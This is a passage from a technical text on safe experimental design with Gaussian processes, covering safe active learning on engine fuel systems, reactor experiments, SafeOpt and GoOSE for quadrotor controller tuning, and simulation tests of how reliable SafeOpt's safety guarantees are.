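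For the CRM, Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating the trial under many possible dose-toxicity curves before it starts, including one in which even the lowest dose is too toxic. Some regulators may ask to see the results, and may also require investigators to observe the first patient at a new dose before treating anyone else at it. Concern about treating several people at once grew after disastrous phase I trials of two drugs, TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474. A waiting period limits how many people receive a mistaken dose, even if the model is wrong.

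## Mapping an engine on a test bench without crossing its limits

Engineers using an engine test bench can choose each measurement purely for the information it provides, because they have no patient to treat. They want a model of the engine across its whole operating range to tune its controls. Some settings would damage the engine, and nobody knows in advance exactly which ones.

In *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, Schillinger (2019) studied the fuel supply of a petrol engine at Bosch Engineering. A pump compresses the fuel and feeds it into a pipe called the rail, which distributes it to the injectors. The engineers vary the engine speed and the pump's control signal, and measure the rail pressure. Some combinations of speed and signal push the pressure above what the parts can withstand. A relief valve limits the pressure, but it is an emergency device unsuitable for frequent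 use.

### Two models and one rule

In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for such machines. It is now usually called safe active learning, where "active learning" is the machine-learning term for choosing data one measurement at a time. The method uses two Gaussian processes: f models the output the engineers want to predict, and g models a "health" value that is positive at safe inputs and negative at unsafe ones. For the fuel system, Schillinger set the limit at 25 megapascals (MPa) and defined the health value as 1 − pressure/25, so a pressure of 5 MPa scores 0.8 and the limit scores 0.

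The engineers begin with a few measurements at settings they know to be safe, and fit both models. The next input is then

the x that maximises σ_f²(x), subject to μ_g(x) − ν·σ_g(x) ≥ 0.

Here σ_f(x) is the standard deviation of the first model's prediction, μ_g(x) and σ_g(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted health value, and ν sets the degree of caution. The engineers measure at that input, refit both models and repeat until their budget runs out. With uniform noise, this rule picks the permitted input with the highest EIG.

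The condition on g is a chance constraint. With ν = 2.33, an input qualifies only if its probability of being safe under the model is at least 99%. If the predicted pressure is 20 MPa, for example, the standard deviation of that prediction can be at most about 2.1 MPa.

A continuous health value changes as the settings approach the limit, so engineers can locate the limit without crossing it, which yes-or-no results do not allow. On the real fuel system, Schillinger also tried an older method that worked through 25 evenly spread settings and recorded only whether each one it measured was safe. The method had to measure some unsafe settings before it could identify others, and three of the 25 broke the limit before it correctly skipped three more.

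Some machines give a usable reading only while they are safe, so Schreiter and colleagues designed their safety model to accept both numerical readings and yes-or-no labels. The labels caused a problem in an artificial example of Schillinger's, where the method chose five unsafe inputs in a row, all very close together. An "unsafe" label is consistent with a health value just below zero, so an input a tiny distance away still looked acceptable. In a later application, Schillinger recorded every breach as a health value of −0.1 and used an ordinary Gaussian process.

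### How far the first steps can go

Schreiter and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on holding a pendulum upright. But they assumed the settings of the Gaussian processes were known beforehand. The most important of these is the length-scale, which is roughly how far an input must move before the function changes appreciably.

Suppose the health model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and its covariance function is exp(−d²/2λ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and λ is the length-scale. The engineers take one reading with negligible noise and get a health value of 0.8. With ν = 2.33, the rule then allows inputs up to a third of a length-scale away. If the engineers have overestimated λ by a factor of three, the permitted step is three times too long, but the calculated probability of safety at the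 end of it is still 99%.

Schillinger found that length-scale estimates from few measurements are often too large. In simulations of the fuel system, each run had 25 measurements and a required safety probability of 99%. In some runs, Schillinger estimated the length-scale from initial measurements in a small area known to be safe. In others, Schillinger took no initial measurements and estimated the length-scale during the run, with a cap that was loosened as data accumulated. The figures are averages over ten runs.

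| Initial measurements | Unsafe measurements | Error of the final pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 4.51% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.29% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.03% |
| None, with a capped length-scale | 0.8 | 0.30% |

With five initial measurements, the method chose the other 20, and almost three quarters of those were unsafe. If the model's probabilities had been right, the expected number would have been at most 0.2. Starting with 20 measurements nearly eliminated unsafe ones but left only five for exploring, so the final model was worse than with 12. The capped version avoids having to guess how many initial measurements to take. It began with a length-scale of a quarter of the input range, kept that as a ceiling for the first ten measurements, doubled the ceiling until the 20th and then removed it. Even so, about 3% of its measurements were unsafe, three times the rate the constraint was supposed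 to allow.

### Systems that respond to their recent past

So far each reading has depended only on the current setting. But the rail pressure also depends on how the speed and the pump signal have just changed, and engineers need to model that too. They therefore have to move the inputs along a path, and the whole path has to be safe.

Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, extended the method to this case. Their models take as input the current settings together with several earlier ones. The path consists of short sections, such as straight ramps, each starting where the last one stopped, so the method has to choose only where the next ramp ends. For a ramp with five measurement points, the Gaussian process gives a 5 × 5 covariance matrix Σ in place of a single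 variance. The EIG becomes

½ log det(I + Σ/σ²),

where det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. Zimmer and colleagues maximise the determinant of Σ, which is closely related. The safety constraint now requires that all five health values be positive together with probability above 1 − α.

The engineers also show how to turn a limit on the whole run's risk into a limit on each section's. If a run of N sections may fail with probability at most δ, they allow each section a failure probability of α = δ/N. The chance that at least one section fails is at most the sum of the sections' chances, N × δ/N = δ. With 250 sections and a total risk of 5%, each section may carry a risk of only 0.02%. If each carried a risk of 1% instead, and the risks were independent, the run would have a 92% chance of failing.

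This stricter limit seems to restrict exploration surprisingly little. For single measurements, the permitted risk is fifty times smaller, but ν rises only from 2.33 to 3.54 and the first step in the calculation above shrinks only from 0.33 to 0.22 of a length-scale, because a normal distribution puts very little probability far from its mean. The proof assumes that the health model's stated uncertainty is exactly right, including these extreme probabilities, and a few initial measurements can hardly establish that. Zimmer and colleagues themselves offer the result as a rule of thumb for choosing α.

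Zimmer and colleagues applied the method to a high-pressure fuel injection system with a pressure limit of 18 MPa. The model's seven inputs were the current engine speed, its three previous values, and three values of the pump signal. The run began with 25 ramps around a point that an expert had chosen as safe, followed by 250 ramps chosen by the method. The health model started with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it treated unexplored settings as unsafe until nearby readings indicated that they were safe. If the pressure exceeded the limit, the system interrupted the ramp. Over five repetitions, the method learned the pressure model and the extent of the safe region faster than one that picked ramps at random from those passing the same safety test. When run without a safety constraint on a simulated problem, both this method and an older one based on a different measure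 of information broke the limit in more than 40% of cases.

Zimmer and colleagues also proved that the average determinant of Σ tends to zero as sections accumulate, so predictions become precise on average. The 2024 correction narrowed this result to sections that start from the same points as those the method chose. The safe version also covers only sections that pass the safety test. A safe region that never passes the test, like the higher loads on the machine in the first example, can stay unknown indefinitely.

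On a live engine, such a method must also have the next ramp ready before the current one ends. Schillinger's implementation on a real petrol engine split planning, measuring and model fitting between three processor cores, and usually took a reading every 40 milliseconds, with occasional pauses. Before approving a ramp, it also checked the route from the ramp's end back to a known safe point. This check protects the engine if the next reading is bad, but requires more computation.

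The safety check was the slowest part of the planning. The probability that every point on a ramp is safe has no simple formula, so Schillinger drew 10,000 random sets of health values from the model and counted how many were positive throughout. A permitted risk of 0.02% corresponds to two unsafe draws in 10,000, too few for a reliable estimate. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes* instead derives a provable bound from the median of the most extreme value along the ramp, which takes far fewer draws to estimate. Tests on a real engine supported the approach.

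### When the equations are known

A Gaussian process assumes little about how an engine works. For a chemical reactor, by contrast, engineers can often write down equations for the reactions, and the experiment only has to estimate a few constants in them.

Petsagkourakis and Galvanin (2020), in *Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes*, choose inputs for such experiments by maximising Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted outcomes respond to small changes in the unknown constants. When there are several constants, Fisher information is a matrix, and the product used earlier to compare pairs of drug doses is the determinant of one such matrix. Because this sensitivity depends on the values of the constants, they average the information over the plausible values.

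The usual way to keep these experiments safe is to estimate a range of plausible values for the equations' constants from earlier data, then run only experiments that the equations predict will be safe across most or all of that range. This assumes that the equations are right and that there is plenty of data, but there is little data at the start of an experiment. The equations can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a pump that delivers slightly more than its setting or a badly calibrated instrument.

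Petsagkourakis and Galvanin therefore apply the chance constraint to the real plant and use a Gaussian process to model the difference between the plant and the equations. Suppose the equations predict a reactor temperature of 90°C, the limit is 100°C, and earlier runs suggest the plant will be 4°C hotter than predicted, with a standard deviation of 2°C. The engineer can then be 95% sure the temperature will stay below 97.3°C, so the experiment may go ahead. The method also keeps each new experiment within a trust region, an area around the current operating point where the corrected model should be adequate, and adjusts the region after each result. They demonstrated the method on models of flow reactors.

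The equations are used to choose informative experiments, and their past errors help determine which experiments are safe. This division is sensible because a poor set of equations may waste an experiment, but it should cause an accident only if the Gaussian process also mispredicts the mismatch. Such a misprediction is most likely far from earlier experiments, and the trust region excludes experiments there.

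*Not All Actions Are Created Equal* (2023) addresses a similar problem in robotics, where the unknown constants belong to the equations of motion. It uses the EIG about the constants, so it can handle nonlinear systems and uncertainty that is not normally distributed. The method describes each candidate path by a few numbers and computes averages by cubature, which replaces a large random sample with a small set of chosen points. On a detailed vehicle model, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than earlier Bayesian methods. It guarantees safety under what the paper's abstract calls "mild assumptions".

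The two approaches suit different kinds of error. Averaging over the constants of a vehicle model protects against wrong values for, say, its mass or tyre grip, but not against an effect that the equations leave out. The reactor method can at least detect such an effect from its past errors, if the effect has already appeared in the region where the engineers have been working.

### A policy trained on simulated systems

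Unless the equations are known, all these methods must refit Gaussian processes and search for the best safe input after every measurement. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) moved this computation ahead of the experiment by training a design policy. Their training resembles that of Deep Adaptive Design, but it covers unknown functions instead of a fixed set of parameters and penalizes unsafe inputs.

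The training loop is much the same, except that the computer draws two random functions from Gaussian processes, one for the output and one for safety. It also takes a few starting measurements near the centre of the input space, and gives the network the number of measurements still to come. The total score for a run is the sum of a score for each input. Averaged over outcomes, and leaving out a constant, the score for one input is

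log s − log max(0.05, p),

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted output and p is the predicted probability that the input is unsafe.

The first term rewards inputs with uncertain outcomes. The second penalises risk only above 5%, so making an already safe input safer does not improve the score. When Li and colleagues removed this threshold, the safety term outweighed the exploration term.

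This is less strict about safety than the older methods, which reject any input over the threshold, however informative. Here, enough uncertainty can outweigh the risk, so an input with a 50% chance of being unsafe scores as well as one with a 5% chance if its predicted output is ten times as uncertain.

In tests, the policy seldom made that trade. Li and colleagues tried it on two mathematical test functions, aerodynamic data from a booster rocket, measurements from a Bosch engine and a simulation of the fuel injection system from Zimmer and colleagues' experiment. More than 95% of the inputs it chose were safe on every task. Its final models were about as accurate as those from standard safe active learning on three tasks and slightly less accurate on the other two, which were one of the test functions and the fuel system. On all five tasks, they were more accurate than models built from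 randomly chosen safe inputs.

The gain in speed was much larger. The policy was 10 to 600 times faster than the methods it was compared with, all of which fitted a model during the experiment. On the fuel system, it took less than 0.1 seconds to choose an input, while a version of safe active learning with unusually fast model fitting took about 8.4 seconds. Training on one graphics card took about 12 hours for the fuel system, which has seven inputs, and 2.5 hours for problems with two inputs. The trained policy can then be used on any problem that has the same number of inputs and resembles the simulated ones.

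The fuel system test allowed 100 measurements, so a safe share above 95% means fewer than five breaches per run on average. That may be acceptable on a bench that cuts off a ramp as soon as the pressure is too high, but not if a single breach would destroy the engine. The tests also put no engine at risk, since the policy for the Bosch engine chose among about 800 existing measurements.

### When the real system differs from the simulated ones

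The policy's safety depends largely on the functions it was trained on. Li and colleagues assumed that the safe region surrounds the centre of the input space and that the noise is modest. With every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard training functions had length-scales of at least 0.2, and 0.3 on average, so almost none of them resembled an engine whose pressure shoots up within a few hundredths of the range. For the fuel system, Li and colleagues chose a separate range of length-scales for each of the seven inputs, based on plausible operating values. The policy's good result on that system therefore depended partly on knowledge that engineers may not have about a new machine.

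Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee, but argue that the older methods' guarantees depend on well-chosen settings for the Gaussian process, which engineers rarely have. Schillinger's simulations support this argument. When the length-scale was wrong, most of the chosen measurements were unsafe despite a nominal 99% safety requirement.

Still, the older methods have practical advantages that do not depend on the proof. They give a probability of safety for each input, so engineers can compare these probabilities with the breaches that occur and demand more caution partway through a run. The search can also find that no input is safe enough, in which case Schillinger's system returned to a safe point and tried again. The policy gives only the next input, always proposes one, and has to be retrained to become more cautious. Engineers could check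 each proposal with a separate Gaussian process before using it. Checking one input is much quicker than searching for the best one, but fitting the process would use up some of the time saved, and engineers would again need a way to set its length-scale.

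## Tuning a quadrotor while it flies

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors. Its controller compares the vehicle's position with its target position and converts the difference into steering commands. A few numbers, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts. If the gains are too low, the vehicle lags behind its target, and if they are too high, it can oscillate and crash. Engineers can calculate initial gains from a model of the vehicle, but they usually make the final adjustments by hand in test flights.

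The design x is now a set of gains, and each measurement is a short flight that gives a performance score, f(x). The engineers on the test bench wanted a model accurate across the engine's whole range, but here the goal is only to find the best gains, so there is little use in modeling mediocre ones precisely. The standard tool is Bayesian optimization, which fits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses it to search for the maximum. It often tries settings far from any already tested, and some of them would crash the vehicle.

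In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimization that tries only settings it can certify as safe. A setting is safe if its true performance is at least a threshold h. This definition suits a quadrotor because an unstable vehicle usually scores very badly. Sui and colleagues also considered medical uses, such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries without causing pain.

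### Moving outward from a safe setting

SafeOpt needs a seed, at least one setting that the engineers already know to be safe. To certify any other setting, it needs a limit on how fast performance can change as the settings change, called the Lipschitz constant, L. If two settings are a distance d apart, their performance differs by at most L × d.

Suppose the controller has a single gain with settings from 1 to 10, the threshold is 0, and L is 2 per step. If setting 4 scores at least 3, then setting 5 scores at least 1 and is safe. Setting 6 could score −1, so SafeOpt can't certify it yet.

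Flights give noisy scores, so SafeOpt works with the lower and upper edges of the confidence bound, l(x) and u(x). Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores and compute l(x) and u(x) for every setting, keeping any tighter edge from an earlier round.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, for some x already in the set.
3. Find the expanders, which are the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
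4. Find the potential maximisers, which are the safe settings that might be the best. Their upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, fly the setting with the widest gap between u(x) and l(x).

Suppose that after several flights the safe set contains settings 3 to 6.

| Setting | Lower edge | Upper edge | Gap | Might enlarge the safe set? | Might be the best? |
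|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | Yes, to setting 2 | No |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | No | No |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | Yes, to setting 7 | No |

SafeOpt flies setting 6 next. Setting 6 can't be the best, because its upper edge is below the lower edge of setting 5. But if the flight raises setting 6's lower edge to 2, setting 7 joins the safe set. Setting 4 performs well, but SafeOpt doesn't fly it again for now, because no result there could enlarge the safe set or beat setting 5.

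SafeOpt and safe active learning on the test bench both measure where uncertainty is highest, but SafeOpt considers only settings relevant to finding the best one.

The expanders are essential. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper edge, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. Both methods were very unlikely to fall below the threshold. But the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local peak, because it did not test the low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that led to a higher peak. Sui and colleagues also tried SafeOpt on a database of film ratings, where a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the overall average. SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film.

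### How wide the confidence bound must be

The confidence bounds at each setting x are μ(x) ± b·σ(x), where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian process and b is a multiplier. On the test bench, the engineers took b from the normal distribution, which assumes that the true curve is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Sui and colleagues' proof instead assumes that the curve is fixed but unknown and that its complexity is limited.

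The measure of complexity is the RKHS norm, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that can be built from a given covariance function k. One way to build such a function is to add up bumps, each centred on a setting xⱼ and scaled by a number αⱼ:

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), with norm² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose k(x, x) is 1 everywhere and two neighbouring settings have a covariance of 0.9, which implies that they should perform almost alike. A function that equals 1 at both settings can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least 4.47. If the covariance were 0, the second function could have a norm as low as 1.41. The same function can therefore have a small norm under one covariance function and a large norm under another.

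A limit on the norm limits how fast the function can change. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause use the limit as a Lipschitz constant and define the distance between two settings as √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)). For the two neighbouring settings this distance is 0.447, and multiplying it by 4.47 gives 2, exactly the drop from 1 to −1.

Sui and colleagues set the multiplier after t measurements to

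b = √(2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ)),

where B is an upper limit on the square of the norm and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The remaining term, γ, is the largest EIG about the curve that any t measurements could provide, in nats. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use a tighter formula:

b = B + 4σ·√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)),

where B now limits the norm itself and σ describes the size of the noise.

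Suppose the norm is at most 2, σ is 0.5, γ is 10 after 30 flights, and δ is 5%. The first formula gives a multiplier of about 886, and the second gives 9.5. The norm hardly affects the first multiplier because the other term is so large, but raising the limit on the norm from 2 to 4 raises the second multiplier to 11.5. If the true norm exceeds the limit, the confidence bound may miss the true curve, and the guarantee no longer applies.

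With multipliers this large, SafeOpt would hardly ever leave its seed. Turchetta and colleagues used 3 in their simulations, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their first quadrotor controller. They acknowledge that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk of each flight, not of the whole run. With a multiplier of 2, a setting would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe if the lower edge of its confidence interval were on the threshold and the curve really were a draw from the Gaussian process. In practice, most flights use settings further inside the safe set.

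### What the theorem guarantees

No cautious method is guaranteed to find the best setting overall, so the theorem compares SafeOpt with the best setting it could reach safely. The reachable region starts as the seed and grows in steps. Each step adds every setting that the engineers could certify as safe using the Lipschitz constant if they knew the performance of every setting already in the region to within an error ε. The steps repeat until no more settings qualify.

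The theorem assumes that there is a finite number of settings, that every setting in the seed is safe, and that the limits on the norm and on the Lipschitz constant are correct. The noise must have an average of zero whatever the earlier results were, and a known maximum size. If the multiplier follows the first formula above, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every setting that SafeOpt tries, however long it runs, has a true performance of at least h.
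- After a finite number of measurements, t\*, the setting with the highest lower edge performs within ε of the best setting in the reachable region.

The probability covers the whole run, unlike a limit on each test, and defining it requires no prior over curves. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that in their version an adversary could choose the curve, provided its norm stays within the limit. The only randomness is in the measurement noise.

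The guarantee of finding a good setting applies only within the reachable region, and a much better setting may lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. A safe setting can also block the search if its score is too low. In the example with L = 2, a setting must score at least 2 to certify its neighbour as safe. If setting 6 truly scores 1.8, SafeOpt can't pass it, even if every setting beyond it is safe. A larger L makes each step more cautious but shrinks the reachable region, much as the cap of 1/5 stopped the load tests at load 4.

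The number of measurements, t\*, is the smallest whole number for which

t\* / (b²·γ) ≥ C·(N + 1) / ε²,

where b and γ take their values after t\* measurements, C is 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²), and N is the number of settings that would be reachable if ε were zero. With the figures from the previous example, 100 reachable settings and an ε of 0.5, t\* is more than ten billion flights. With the tighter multiplier it is still more than a million. The second statement is therefore reassuring only in principle, and whether SafeOpt finds good settings in a practical number of flights is a question for experiments.

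### Thirty flights

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran SafeOpt on a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, while overhead cameras tracked its movement. The controller had two gains, one multiplying the position error and the other the velocity. In each flight the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and the score covered five seconds. It penalised position errors, unwanted movement and strong control commands.

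The engineers gave SafeOpt 10,000 combinations of gains to choose from, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. They started from a combination that was stable but performed poorly, and set the safety threshold slightly below its performance. If the threshold had been equal to the initial performance, SafeOpt could not have certified any neighbouring combination as safe.

They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to specify for a real vehicle. Instead, a setting counts as safe if the lower edge of its own confidence bound is above the threshold. To find the expanders, the computer refits the Gaussian process as if a flight at a given setting had scored exactly at the upper edge of that setting's bound, then checks whether any new setting becomes safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues later proved that this version stays safe with the same probability if the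 multiplier is large enough, but not that it explores the whole reachable region.

SafeOpt ran 30 flights, and none of the settings it tried performed below the threshold. The first three flights tested gains close to the starting ones. The next flights tested more widely spread gains to enlarge the safe set, and later ones concentrated on gains near the best. The vehicle's response went from poor to smooth and fast. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and don't give a percentage. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at the far corner of the range, where the uncertainty was greatest and the gains make the vehicle unstable.

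The result is encouraging, but 30 flights can't establish a low failure rate. A method that failed on 5% of flights would complete 30 without a failure about one time in five. The flights also tested a practical version of SafeOpt rather than the conditions of the theorem, because the engineers used a multiplier of 2.

It probably helped that Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the length-scale before the first flight and kept it fixed, at 0.05 in a range of gains 0.7 wide. Schillinger's worst results on the fuel system came from estimating it from a few early measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that engineers should choose a short length-scale if in doubt, because the guarantee then still holds and the only drawback is that tuning takes more flights.

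### A safety measure that missed the danger

The first experiment used a single score for both performance and safety. This isn't always suitable, since a robot's quickest route may pass close to an obstacle. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2016 version of SafeOpt therefore allows any number of separate safety constraints. Each constraint has its own predictions and confidence bounds, and a setting joins the safe set only if these bounds show that it meets every constraint. The next flight tests the expander or potential maximiser with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds, either for performance or for any one constraint.

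Tests on a second controller showed why this was necessary. It had two settings: a time constant, with smaller values making the vehicle respond more aggressively, and a damping ratio, which limits oscillation. The engineers wanted the vehicle to make the same one-metre move with the smallest average tracking error, the distance between the vehicle and its target. When they also used tracking error as the only measure of safety, SafeOpt allowed time constants as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the start, and the run ended in a serious crash.

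*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021), the journal version of the work, explains why. The first controller's score penalised strong commands, so it gave some warning as the gains approached dangerous values. A score based on tracking error has no such penalty and favours aggressive settings. When the vehicle crashes, performance drops abruptly, which breaks the assumption that nearby settings perform alike. The fuel system was easier to protect because its pressure rose gradually towards the limit.

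The engineers then added a constraint that gave earlier warning. A quadrotor that is close to losing control tends to oscillate, so they limited its rate of rotation to 0.5 radians per second. This limit was tight, because the move was difficult to perform at less than 0.4. SafeOpt now stopped before breaking the limit and instead improved performance by increasing the damping, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant without too much rotation.

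In a third experiment, the vehicle followed a point moving at 1 metre per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The constraints were the same limit on rotation and an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres. With the initial settings, the vehicle lagged behind the point and flew too small a circle. SafeOpt corrected this without trying a setting that broke either constraint.

The engineers then included speed in the Gaussian process, so results at one speed also provided evidence about similar speeds. They repeatedly chose the highest speed for which the model already certified some setting as safe, and reached 1.8 metres per second. At that speed the best settings were gentler than at 1 metre per second, and the tracking error was only just within its limit. Settings tuned at the lower speed would have been unsafe at the higher one, so a certificate of safety applies only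 to the conditions the model covers.

### Testing safety only where it matters

SafeOpt can waste flights on enlarging the safe set in directions where good settings are unlikely. Turchetta and colleagues' method, Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE), tests a setting's safety only if the search for the best setting requires it. GoOSE can be added to an ordinary optimizer that has no safety rules.

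The optimizer may propose any setting that could still be safe according to its upper confidence bound. If GoOSE can already certify the proposal, the engineers try it. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how useful they would be as steps towards the proposal. It finds the most useful settings that an experiment inside the safe set might certify, then runs the most uncertain of those experiments. It repeats this until it certifies the proposal or finds that it can't, even with the constraint known to within ε. If it can't, it discards the proposal and the optimizer suggests another.

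In the earlier table, settings 3 and 6 are both expanders, and SafeOpt would eventually fly both if their bounds stayed wide. If the optimizer proposed setting 7, GoOSE would fly setting 6 but not setting 3, because setting 3 could only help certify setting 2.

GoOSE's safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's and holds for any way of ranking the settings. In the worst case, GoOSE still has to explore the whole reachable region. In simulations on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, it found good settings sooner than SafeOpt or StageOpt, a related method that explores first and then optimizes. The advantage was larger with two variables because the edge of the safe set contains many more points irrelevant to the best setting.

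Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover looking for a safe route across Mars, using real terrain maps. GoOSE found its first route with 30% as many measurements as a method that explored the safe terrain without regard to the destination. A rover also has to avoid places it can't leave, a problem that doesn't arise when each flight is a separate trial.

### Information about safety itself

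SafeOpt and GoOSE both choose the most uncertain setting from a shortlist, but an uncertain result isn't always informative about the safety of other settings. In 2022, Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, proposed measuring that information directly. For any setting z, let Ψ(z) be 1 if z is safe and 0 if it isn't. The information that an experiment at x provides about the safety of z is

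I(x, z) = H[Ψ(z)] − the average of H[Ψ(z)] after seeing the outcome at x,

where H is the entropy. This is the expected information gain, with the safety of z as the unknown quantity. The method considers every x in the safe set and every z anywhere, and runs the experiment at the x belonging to the pair with the highest I(x, z). The chosen z usually lies outside the safe set, since that is where safety is most uncertain.

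The exact average has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy, in nats, with a close approximation,

H[Ψ(z)] ≈ log 2 × exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π log 2)),

where μ(z) is the predicted margin of safety and σ(z) its standard deviation. The entropy is highest when the predicted margin is zero, and falls as the margin moves away from zero or its uncertainty shrinks. With this approximation, the computer can calculate I(x, z) directly instead of simulating outcomes.

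Suppose an uncertified setting has an even chance of being safe, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the noise variance is 0.25. One safe setting has a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the uncertified setting, while another has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4. If both are expanders, SafeOpt chooses the second because it is more uncertain. The new method chooses the first because testing it would provide 0.23 bits about whether the uncertified setting is safe, compared with 0.06 bits from the second. If the noise variance at the first setting were 2, testing it would also provide 0.06 bits. SafeOpt does not account for such differences in noise when it compares the settings' uncertainty.

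The 2022 method only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds a search for the best setting. For each safe setting, the new method calculates how much information a test would provide about safety elsewhere and how much it would provide about the best achievable performance. It then tests the setting for which the larger of the two is highest. If the confidence bounds hold, every setting it tries is safe, and with a finite number of settings it eventually certifies the whole reachable region. The paper defines this region by what the Gaussian process can certify, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

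On 50 random functions of two variables, which matched the assumptions of both methods, the new method and SafeOpt performed about equally well and broke the constraint at similarly low rates. The new method did better on a function designed so that the route to the best setting passed through a long stretch just above the safety threshold. To cross it, a method has to measure performance there very precisely. SafeOpt took longer to do this when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low.

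The new method also did better than SafeOpt-style methods in tests with four and six variables, finding higher-performing settings across 30 runs with the same number of experiments. In these tests, two equally good settings lay on opposite sides of the starting point, and one side was noisier than the other. The SafeOpt-style methods sampled both sides about equally often and stayed closer to the starting point.

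The calculation is harder because the computer has to search over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables. For the larger problems, Bottero and colleagues restricted each search to a randomly chosen line through the space of settings. Comparing the two kinds of information also works best if performance and safety use similar scales. Bottero and colleagues report that users generally choose a constant for the multiplier in the confidence bound, because the RKHS norm is difficult to estimate.

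## Testing the safety guarantee in ten thousand simulated runs

The quadrotor engineers used a multiplier of 2, far below what SafeOpt's theorem requires, and 30 flights are too few to measure how that affected the failure rate. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the effect in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) using simulations, where an unsafe test does no damage.

The test used 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. Each function's safety threshold was a little below its average value, so some settings were safe and others were not. SafeOpt received the correct covariance function and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. It ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run and fresh noise each time. A run failed if it tested even one unsafe setting. Where the theorem applied, it allowed at most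 1% of runs to fail.

| Basis for safety | Failed runs, average of 100 functions | Failed runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Theoretical bound, norm understated at 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Theoretical bound, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Theoretical bound, norm overstated at 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
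| Known slope and noise limits (LoSBO) | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the distance from the threshold to the chosen setting's value, divided by the distance from the threshold to the maximum.

On the worst function, the multiplier of 2 led to unsafe tests in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the understated norm did so in 1,338. The averages over the 100 functions are much lower, and the average for the understated norm is below 1%. But the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, with only the noise being random. With the understated norm, an engineer with one machine could therefore face a 13% chance of an unsafe test despite the low average.

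The confidence bound itself also failed very unevenly across functions. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues took 100 random measurements of a function and checked whether the band with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. It failed for 2,727 of 10,000 data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread that large means the band nearly always held for some functions and nearly always failed for others.

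With the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe tests in a million runs, although the theorem would have allowed 10,000 failures. The correct bound is therefore more conservative than necessary, and almost a third of the runs never got started.

These runs show that the rule of thumb can fail badly even when the covariance function and the Lipschitz constant are right. They used artificial functions, so 28.62% is not an estimate of how often a real quadrotor would crash.

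### Why engineers used a multiplier of 2

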